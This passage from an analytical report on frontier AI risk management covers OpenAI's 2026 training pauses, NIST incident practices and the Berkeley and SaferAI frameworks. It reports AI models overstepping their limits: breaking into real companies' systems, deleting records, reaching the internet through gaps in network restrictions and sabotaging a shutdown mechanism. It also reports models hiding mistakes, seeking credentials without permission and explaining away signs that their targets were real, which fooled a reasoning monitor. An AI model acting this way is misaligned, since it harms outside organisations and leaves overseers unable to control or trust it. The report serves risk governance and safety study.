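- Losses have a fat tail, so that extreme outcomes are unusually probable.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison could already justify prevention, so the rule adds little. B meets neither condition on the register's figures, since its expected loss is a third of the model's benefit. But once the company allows for a fat tail, as in the earlier table of attacks of different sizes, the average is 775 deaths a year, or $7.75 billion at $10 million per life. Even half of that is more than the model is worth, so the company should hold the model back on expected loss alone.

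C comes closest to the fourth condition. Sunstein is cautious about avoiding the worst case when doing so would cost a great deal or give up very large gains. Avoiding it is therefore easier to defend for a model worth $3 billion a year than for one that might cure several major diseases.

### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

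The two main reasons OpenAI gave were the incident itself and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. At that stage, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level of capability, which it calls Critical. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

A Critical rating under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not require the company to stop permanently. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, including during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards met this standard for release.

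The evidence for the safeguards was substantial. In tests involving requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Other tests tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. The earlier model, without its production safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The other safeguards have to catch whatever Astra fails to refuse. But "sufficiently" has no number attached here either, so a reader can't tell what failure rate would have led OpenAI to delay the release.

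On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be training offline got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used a public chatbot service. OpenAI explained that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. Monitoring did flag the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

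OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The problem this time was the model's own behaviour, rather than the barriers around it as in the September pause. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

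The company has since made its reviews more formal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Reuters report, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

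OpenAI didn't cite a probability of catastrophe to explain any of these decisions. The September pause followed a simpler rule from the hazard-based framing, under which a company stops when an assumption in its safety case proves false and restarts after fixing the problem and retesting. A company can apply this rule without settling the dispute about C. But the rule depends on the company writing down the right assumptions and checking them, and OpenAI itself decided when the repair was good enough.

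Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI did in August. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's investigation of its models soon gave reasons to doubt how much its earlier tests could detect.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released products.

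| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
| Internal research model | It broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. |
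| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on these statements. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

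The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident, it continued the attack most of the time.

These findings support two explanations of the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the partner had isolated the tests as intended, but a better-behaved model would also have stopped. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, down from about 80%. Anthropic is cautious about that comparison because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

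Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. The same mistaken argument could therefore undermine both the model's restraint and the monitor meant to back it up, which is especially relevant to C.

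OpenAI's agents were also running with reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's later investigation found that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission as early as late May.

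Meta has disclosed that one of its models accessed a real organisation during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Four leading developers have been affected, so it is hard to blame these incidents on one company's carelessness or one unusual model.

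### A common definition of incidents and near misses

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The practices are for organisations that already train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the title refers to super intelligence.

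The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set on its task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

In Anthropic's four cases, the models were prompted to break into a target but not told which systems were out of bounds, so a developer might have argued that they had broken no rule. Because the agencies' definition includes the word "implicit", breaking into a stranger's systems would still be a control incident. A near miss would be a test in which the same configuration error left a model connected to the internet, but the model noticed and did nothing.

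"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directs, for example by planting hidden instructions in a document that the agent reads. The agencies sensibly wanted to separate a loss of control from an ordinary cyberattack. But someone who uses a model to plan entry B is giving it instructions, so even a narrowly prevented attack would fall outside both definitions. A company needs a separate system to record attempted misuse.

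The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves work |
| Respond | Preserve and analyse evidence, and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected, notify the government and inform the public |

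Under Prepare, the agencies advise giving agents only the access they need and clear instructions about what is out of bounds. Developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit errors in a system's configuration, as they did in Anthropic's tests. Developers should also plan how to respond to particular scenarios, automate those responses where possible and practise them. Before OpenAI needed its automatic shutdown, a drill might have revealed that it did not work.

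The Recover stage amounts to a limited stop rule, since agents should not resume until the developer has verified the containment. It applies only after something has gone wrong, and the agencies set no standard of proof for this verification. They do ask developers to define severity scores, which could help a company avoid dismissing early warnings, like those OpenAI's team saw in May, as minor oddities.

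OpenAI had already set itself deadlines for reporting incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations can take longer. The six incidents OpenAI disclosed at the same time included cases where models hid mistakes, looked for login credentials without permission and exchanged messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate.

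### What each framing would record

The three framings would lead a company to write very different entries for the same event:

| Framing | OpenAI's September breach | Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | No reported harm to people | Intrusions into outside systems, but no reported injuries |
| Hazard-based | Network restrictions and the automatic shutdown failed, while monitoring worked | A test environment had the wrong settings, and the model explained away signs that its targets were real |
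| Enterprise | Lost training time and some damage to reputation | The cost of an investigation and some damage to reputation |

A harm-based assessor could reasonably rate both events as minor, because the people affected suffered little. The entry would at least list the affected outsiders, which could prompt the company to notify them. An enterprise assessor would also record a small loss. That entry could even discourage caution in an executive who looked only at company losses, because most of the cost of the September breach probably came from the pause that followed.

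Only a hazard-based record of an event shows which safeguards failed and therefore what to repair. A company that instead records events by the damage they caused will learn little from them until the damage is large.

### What a near miss reveals about a catastrophe

A control incident that does little damage is, in a looser sense, a near miss for a catastrophe. It can greatly change the estimated probability of a catastrophe if it tests a step that analysts had only assumed would work.

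Suppose a consultant puts C at 1 in a million per year, on the assumption that the example company's automatic shutdown fails once in 1,000 uses. A reviewer is 99% confident in that failure rate but sees a 1% chance that the shutdown has a serious defect and fails half the time. The shutdown then fails the first time the company needs it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a serious defect is now:

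(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

The reviewer should expect the shutdown to fail about 42% of the time. If the rest of the consultant's estimate is right and the probability of C is proportional to this failure rate, that probability rises to about 1 in 2,400 per year. This is above the break-even point of 1 in 4,200, so under the rule of least expected loss the company should now hold the model back, even though the failure hurt nobody.

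Repairing the shutdown should lower the estimate again, but only as far as test results support. The company would need about 3,000 successful shutdowns in a row, under realistic conditions, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The calculation does not cover the other steps. Anthropic's incidents are good evidence that containment can fail and that capable models can act recklessly. But Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their task or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore much weaker evidence about whether a model would resist people who tried to stop it, which a permanent loss of control would probably require.

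Incidents are also hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, which is about one incident per 47,000 runs. That review missed a fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as serious, which is about one per 120 million transcripts. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, although they are based on nearly the same incidents.

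To estimate how models behave when containment fails, incidents should be divided by the number of runs that gave a model an unintended internet connection and a reason to use it, rather than by either total. Developers should publish that number alongside their incidents, and it should include the runs in which the model stopped. Otherwise, a company that searches harder for incidents will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

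None of this is easy to apply to B. The incidents show that models can attack computer systems without anyone choosing the victim, but they don't show how many people want to cause mass deaths or how often such people get past a model's safeguards. The closest equivalent to a near miss would be a case in which someone with that intent got useful help from a model before the company or the police stopped them. One confirmed case would be strong evidence that the safeguards can fail, but the company would still have to estimate how many similar people it had missed.

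## The Berkeley proposals to extend the NIST framework to frontier models

NIST wants organisations to stop work when catastrophic risks are present, but it gives little detail on how to find and rate those risks or when to reassess them. Since 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have been writing guidance to fill these gaps.

Their first detailed proposal was *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, by Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke. They revised it in February 2023, a month after NIST published the AI RMF. They assumed NIST might lack the resources to write in-depth guidance on catastrophes, so they drafted short, separate pieces that NIST could insert into the framework.

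The AI RMF is voluntary, but Barrett and colleagues expected it to carry some legal weight. Insurers or courts might want a developer to show that it had made reasonable use of the framework, as evidence of due care.

### What the 2022 proposal added

Barrett and colleagues ask developers to list a system's "misuse cases" as well as its intended uses. A misuse case is any way that an attacker or an ordinary user could misuse the system, on purpose or by accident. The term is broader than the misuse that Guide 51 covers, and it includes the attack in entry B of the example register, in which someone uses AI to kill a million people.

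For each misuse case, the developer notes whether someone would be attacking the AI system or using it to attack others, and adds the case to its risk assessment. This work starts at the planning stage and continues until the system is retired, with a review at least once a year. Staff from security, product development, policy and ethics take part.

Barrett and colleagues also tell assessors not to ignore a scenario just because they can't yet measure its probability or size. Entry C, loss of control, would therefore stay on the register while reviewers debated whether its probability was 1 in a million or 1 in 100 per year. The AI RMF already calls for organisations to document the risks they will not measure, but a company could do that once and never review entry C again.

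Assessors should also consider whether their answers would change if they looked beyond the next year, and what else could happen if the system stayed in use for a long time. This matters most for harms that build up slowly, such as doctors' loss of diagnostic skill.

The proposals also add a list of trigger events to the company's register. These are future developments that should make the company reassess a risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest two: a safeguard not working as expected, and much more powerful AI systems arriving sooner than expected. OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September 2026 would be an example of the first.

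Trigger events could also have helped in the STPA example, where a committee's approval stayed in force after engineers connected a model to new tools. If the register had listed new tools as a trigger, the model would have gone back to the committee. But a company can only watch for triggers it has thought of, so the list has the same limits as any other list of scenarios.

Finally, Barrett and colleagues add questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as how a system could affect people's participation in government or their right to decent work. An assessor could use these questions to record outcomes that Guide 51's definition of harm leaves out, such as an election whose result nobody trusts.

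### Five types of systemic risk

Barrett and colleagues borrow five types of systemic risk from work by Mallah and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The examples below are new.

| Type | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | Small harms add up to a major one | Doctors who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to spot tumours unaided |
| Accrued | An event that is unlikely in the short term becomes likely over a longer period | Loss of control has a 1% chance each year |
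| Correlation | Many users or copies of a system run into trouble together, although ordinary tests found nothing wrong | A faulty update gives millions of people the same bad medical advice |
| Latent | A harm that was absent at release appears with new conditions, uses or capabilities | A model becomes dangerous when engineers connect it to new tools |
| Compounding | A harm appears only in combination with another problem or unusual conditions | A weak safeguard does no damage until the monitoring also fails |

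One risk can belong to several types. For instance, a weakness that appears only after release could affect every copy of a model at once.

Accrued risk is the easiest to calculate. At the top of the disputed range, C has a 1% chance of happening each year. If that probability stays the same and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 30 years is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

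A manager who plans one year ahead could reasonably call a 1% annual risk unlikely, but a government planning for the next generation could not. The longer period does not settle the dispute about C, because at the bottom of the range the chance over 30 years is still only about 1 in 33,000.

Correlation risk affects entry A, everyday bad advice, because its annual loss is steady only if its million cases are independent. If one faulty update could cause half a million cases in a week, the average might still be $1 billion a year, but some years would be much worse. In those years, a company that had budgeted for the average could run short of money to compensate people.

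The five types are useful prompts for an assessor who would otherwise look only for sudden accidents. They are especially helpful for identifying accumulated harm, but they don't provide a way to estimate it.

### An impact scale shared by companies and society

Barrett and colleagues also propose a five-level scale for rating the size of an impact, from very low to very high. They took nearly all of it from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing risks to information systems.

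A "high" impact is a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation's operations or assets, or on individuals, other organisations or society. Examples include a major financial loss or a death. "Very high" means multiple effects of this severity. Barrett and colleagues' main addition is a list of factors that could lead to a catastrophe for society, including simultaneous failures across critical infrastructure, badly specified goals, and AI systems that can improve their own capabilities.

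A severe loss to a company can receive the same rating as a catastrophe for society. Suppose the example company has a 1 in 50 chance each year of an outage that stops it from serving customers for a month and costs it $2 billion. The outage rates at least high, because the company can't perform one of its main functions. B also rates at least high. The "very high" rating wouldn't separate them either, since each has more than one severe effect.

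If the company ranks risks with the same rating by likelihood, the outage comes first, because it is 200 times as likely as B. But its expected loss is only $40 million a year, while B's is $1 billion. The shared rating doesn't reflect that B's loss would be 5,000 times as large. Risk matrices have the same problem when their top category has no upper limit.

Barrett and colleagues accepted this kind of overlap partly because they wanted their guidance to be compatible with enterprise risk management, which many businesses and government agencies already use. These organizations could then add the guidance to their existing risk registers. Anything proposed for the first version of the AI RMF also had to be clear, affordable and consistent with existing standards. Barrett and colleagues kept some of NIST's wording for the "moderate" level to stay consistent with SP 800-30, although they thought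 NIST should consider changing it.

The choice was sensible, since a risk left out of the company's main register may never reach its board. But a company that uses the scale should rate effects on society separately from effects on itself. Barrett and colleagues allow numerical estimates in place of the five levels. For general-purpose AI, they suggest estimating possible deaths after the first rating, to find scenarios many times worse than others. That step would separate B from the outage, but it is optional.

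### A separate profile for general-purpose AI

Some of the ideas in the 2022 proposal would be excessive for narrow systems such as spam filters. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommended a separate profile for the small number of large, general-purpose models, so that the companies that build them would do most of the work. Businesses that build products on those models would have less to do, and developers of narrow systems could ignore the profile.

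They also sketched what it might contain. Developers would consider banning open-ended learning with live access to the web, and installing off-switches in data centres before training begins. They would also consider limiting each increase in training computing power to about threefold, and running tests after each one. A developer that wanted to use 100 times as much computing power would need at least five steps, giving it several chances to notice a dangerous capability while it was still weak.

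The suggestion about web access now looks especially good. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for frontier training more than three years later, after its September 2026 breach.

The Berkeley team then wrote a full profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes this version, 1.1, as the first annual update. The profile follows the four functions of the AI RMF and applies to models that a company never releases as well as to those it sells, which matters for C.

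Barrett and colleagues identify a set of high-priority steps as the minimum they expect from users of the profile:

| Function | High-priority steps |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take responsibility for risks the organisation is well placed to assess or reduce. Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organisation. |
| Map | Set limits on unacceptable risk. Identify foreseeable uses and misuses. Check whether the model could have catastrophic effects. |
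| Measure | Use red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet. |
| Manage | Check the other steps before deciding whether to proceed. Use safeguards such as independent audits, gradual scaling and staged release. |

### Govern and Map

Under Govern, Barrett and colleagues assign work to whoever has the information and ability to do it. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on the example company's model, the company should test the model for dangerous capabilities, and the tool's developer should test how well the tool finds tumours. A developer that substantially changes a model through further training should also consider the guidance for the original developer, because the changed model may have new capabilities.

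This division works less well for slow societal harm, which no single company may have enough information to see.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a company have three lines of defence. The research team manages the risks of its own work, a separate risk team checks it, and internal auditors report to the board. The auditors could therefore alert the directors if an entry such as B disappeared when managers merged their registers.

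Under the Map function, developers set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues want these to reflect widely recognised ideas about what is unacceptable to users, affected communities and society, as well as the company's own tolerance. They also recommend leaving a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as engineers in other fields often do.

This is an improvement on letting directors consider only what the company could lose. But the thresholds are meant to prevent risks with a "substantial probability" of a catastrophe that safeguards don't adequately address. Barrett and colleagues don't quantify "substantial", so developers could disagree about whether B's 1 in 10,000 qualifies. Raman and colleagues, also at Berkeley, have suggested more specific capability thresholds.

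The list of possible catastrophes is much stronger. Barrett and colleagues include loss of control, which NIST left out of the twelve risks in its Generative AI Profile. They describe warning signs such as a model deceiving people, recognising that it is being tested, or escaping a test environment and copying itself to another computer. They also cover damage to democratic processes and disruption of the labour market. A company that used the list would be unlikely to miss a whole category of catastrophe.

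The more of these factors a model has, the greater its impact will typically be, especially if they interact. Barrett and colleagues say they may add a scoring system in a later version. Without one, two assessors could agree that a model has four of the factors but disagree about how dangerous it is.

### Measure and Manage

Under Measure, Barrett and colleagues recommend red-teaming before and after a model's final training, since late changes can introduce new weaknesses. They cite Anthropic's advice that experts may need more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it can do in a particular field. If the developer plans to let people download the model, the red team should also test whether its safeguards still work after someone else trains it further.

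Under the Berkeley proposals, risks that nobody can measure should go into a register, with a plan to revisit them. If people discover important new capabilities after release, the developer should repeat the assessment and update its safeguards.

Under Manage, the developer checks or updates all the high-priority steps before deciding whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment. This should happen before a large training run as well as before release, so that safety analysis informs decisions about spending. This timing partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that developers consider hazards too late.

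Staged release is the most specific of the proposed safeguards. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, should first offer the model only through a service the developer controls. It should publish the weights only if no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a "sufficient" period and it is confident that it can manage the risks. The most capable models should have the longest and deepest evaluations. This caution is justified because a developer can't recall downloaded copies.

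However, an uneventful trial period is weak evidence about B. The chance of a year without an attack is 99.99% if B's annual probability is 1 in 10,000, and 99.5% if it is 1 in 200.

The trial period is more useful for learning how often users get past the safeguards and whether the model has capabilities the testers missed. A developer should therefore decide in advance which of these findings would stop it from publishing the weights, rather than wait to see whether anyone is hurt.

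The Berkeley team has also tested the guidance retrospectively on existing models, and for version 1.1 it published a separate document with tests on newer ones. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since surpassed the models that the profile listed as at or near the frontier in August 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B). Retrospective tests can show whether the instructions are clear enough to use, but they are much weaker evidence that the instructions would change a decision, because the developers had already released the models.

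### The 2026 profile for AI agents

In February 2026, Madkour, Newman and colleagues at Berkeley published a profile for AI agents. Version 1.1 of the general profile had listed agents as a subject for future work. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the new profile grades agents' autonomy from L0, meaning none, to L5, where users only observe. Agents at the top two levels need extra oversight, including emergency shutdowns and detailed logs of their actions.

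The profile clearly improves on methods that examine one part of a system at a time. It notes that several harmless abilities can become dangerous in combination, and that an agent that behaves safely alone may cause harm when it works with others. It therefore recommends that red teams test how agents interact. It also recommends treating sufficiently capable agents as untrusted. A company would restrict and monitor such an agent from outside, without first having to settle whether it had bad intentions.

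Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind but criticises its controls as too weak. One objection is that if a person reviews an agent only after it has made a certain number of requests to other software, the agent may already have taken the steps that matter. The article recommends requiring approval before sensitive actions instead.

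That criticism seems too broad. PPC Land reports that the profile also calls for checking an agent's plans before it carries them out, and for human approval before it communicates with the outside world. The critic also has an interest in the argument, since the article promotes their own list of 48 controls.

The objection about shutdowns is more persuasive. An agent may have passed work to other agents before anyone tries to stop it, and stopping the first one does not stop the rest. Suppose an agent in the example company has started 20 others, and shutdowns fail once in every 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 keeps running is about 2%, or 20 times the chance for a single agent. That chance would be higher if an agent tried to resist. Stanford Law School notes that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism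 79 times out of 100.

The profile acknowledges many of the limits. According to PPC Land, it describes methods for measuring deception and long-term harm as underdeveloped and says that researchers categorize agents differently. A company could therefore follow the profile closely and still have little idea of C's probability.

### A framework based on nuclear power and aviation

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, adapts risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, whereas the Berkeley team started with the AI RMF and added guidance for frontier models. It covers identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

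The main difference is how a developer sets its limits. It first chooses a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity, and then translates it into two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators measure how dangerous a model might be, for example by its score on a test of biological knowledge, while key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. If a risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level before work can continue.

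For B, the risk indicator could be the point at which a model can first give an attacker useful help. With a limit of 1 in 100 million per year, the matching control would be safeguards that fail no more than once in 200,000 attempts, as in the earlier calculation. A developer whose safeguards failed 5% of the time would know that it had not met its limit, but under the Berkeley profile it could still argue that the remaining probability wasn't substantial.

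Campos and colleagues also want developers to do much of this work before the final training run, when plans are easier to change. Their framework is therefore better suited to deciding whether to train or release a particular model. The Berkeley profile is better as a checklist of what to consider, particularly for slow harm to society, which is hard to score and to match with a safeguard.

Neither approach removes the two hardest problems. The first is who chooses the tolerance, which will probably be the developer unless a regulator does it. The second is whether the risk estimates are accurate enough to use. The company would be comparing a limit of 1 in 100 million with a chain of estimates that could be wrong by a factor of fifty.

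### Cost, vagueness and voluntary use

Cost is a weak objection to testing for the largest developers. At an assumed $200 an hour, 100 hours of expert red-teaming would cost $20,000, and a hundred such exercises would cost $2 million. The example company expects to earn $1 billion a year from its new model.

Delay is much more expensive. Holding the model back for three months to finish an assessment would cost the company about $250 million in profit, which is 50 times its own expected annual loss from B. A company that considers only its own losses therefore has a strong reason to skip the most important step, waiting until the assessment is complete. According to PPC Land, the agent profile predicts that its demands on resources will exceed those for general-purpose AI, and it raises the concern that competition will lead some companies to neglect the work.

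A company under commercial pressure can also interpret vague terms such as "substantial" and "sufficient" in its own favour. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, calls for a version of the AI RMF for agents, with explicit, enforceable limits on what they may do. It also recommends examining an agent's whole sequence of decisions instead of only its final output. Like the 2022 proposal, it lists compatibility with enterprise risk standards as a condition for success, so the developers of any new version will need to stop effects on the company from hiding effects on society.

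The Berkeley team does not think voluntary guidance is enough either. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, the team called on governments to make safety standards mandatory for developers of these models and to give regulators the authority and resources to enforce them. It also wanted the standards to include criteria for unacceptable risk. Those criteria would need to be more precise than the ones in the profile, because a regulator would have to decide what probability of catastrophe counts as "substantial" before penalising a developer for accepting it.

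## NIST's own frontier guidance and the proposals in Congress

If Congress made safety standards mandatory, as the Berkeley team wants, NIST would be the obvious agency to write them. But NIST is still revising its general framework, has put most of its recent guidance on frontier models in other documents, and cannot require developers to follow any of it.

### The revision of the AI RMF

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF, from January 2023, is still the current version. NIST says on its website that it is revising the framework, but the agency's recent announcements, as of 5 December 2026, include no public draft. Some web pages wrongly describe a version 2.0 as already published. A reviewer should ask any company that claims to follow version 2.0 which document it means.

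The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered the revision, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions would make little difference to how a company handles an AI-assisted attack (entry B in the example register) or loss of control (entry C), but they matter more for societal-scale harm. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put false information among the five most severe AI risks, and a company that lists only the harms NIST mentions could now leave it out.

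NIST can still improve the rest while following the order to delete these references. The most useful addition would explain when a catastrophic risk is "present", since NIST's advice to stop development depends on that word.

In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water services. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile will guide operators of this infrastructure towards specific practices to consider when they use AI. It is therefore mainly for organizations that use AI rather than developers of frontier models.

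Operators need the help, but there are some dangers that no operator can see on its own. Suppose 50 banks rely on one AI supplier, which has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a failure that costs every bank $100 million. Each bank records an expected loss of $1 million a year, which it can easily afford. No bank's risk register includes the possibility that all 50 stop payments at once and lose $5 billion in total. The profile could recommend that operators tell a regulator which AI suppliers they depend on, so that someone can add up the exposure.

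### AI 800-1, the guidance on misuse

NIST's most relevant guidance for entry B is a separate draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then NIST's centre for frontier AI. A dual-use model is one that people could use for serious harm as well as ordinary purposes.

The draft has seven objectives, which the example company could apply to B as follows:

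1. Before building a model, the company works out who might misuse it and how, and predicts what it will be able to do.
2. It decides how much misuse risk it will accept and plans how to stay within that level.
3. It protects the model from theft.
4. It measures the risk by testing the model's dangerous capabilities and having red teams attack its safeguards.
5. Before release, it checks that its safeguards are adequate for the risk it has measured.
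6. After release, it looks for signs of misuse and responds to them.
7. It publishes suitable information about the risk and how it is managing it.

This is much closer to the hazard-based framing than most of the AI RMF. The company has to consider particular attackers and the routes open to them, including the stolen copy in the fault tree for B, and it has to start doing so before the model exists.

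The second step is the weakest because the company chooses its own limit, as it does under the AI RMF. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put risk thresholds first among the five changes it wanted in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). The draft also does little to address C, because an AI system could escape human control without anyone trying to misuse it.

NIST released the first draft of its frontier guidance in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts. The second draft, from 15 January 2025, added an appendix on methods for evaluating models and more advice for other companies in the AI supply chain. Almost two years later, NIST's recent announcements include no final version. A developer can still follow the draft, but an insurer or a court would have less reason to treat it as the accepted standard of care.

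### The centre behind the guidance

The AI Safety Institute has since changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The second change reflects an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI", though Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still wrote "AI" in December. "Super intelligence" in a recent NIST title therefore usually means ordinary AI, not a system that surpasses the best human minds.

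NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency, also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. The National (2026) reported that the consortium's new goals include AI innovation and adoption.

The centre's tasks are better evidence of what it does than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for dangers to national security, and focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". B clearly fits this focus. C is not among the examples, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude C's worst forms, as NIST's evidence rule for the Generative AI Profile did.

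In practice, the centre has taken a broader view. It helped write the October 2026 practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their operators' limits, so it evidently counts milder forms of loss of control as demonstrable risks.

### Guidance outside the framework

Those incident practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not on the AI RMF. Several other recent documents are also separate from the AI RMF. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4 covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. A November draft covers attacks against AI systems and concentrates on agents. NIST (2026) opened it for comment until 18 December.

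The draft that matters most for B concerns uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it on 24 November, and the comment period runs until 22 February 2027. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial measured uplift, and it shows why common standards would help. About 6.6% of the participants without AI completed the core tasks. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group. The final guidance should therefore include a minimum trial size.

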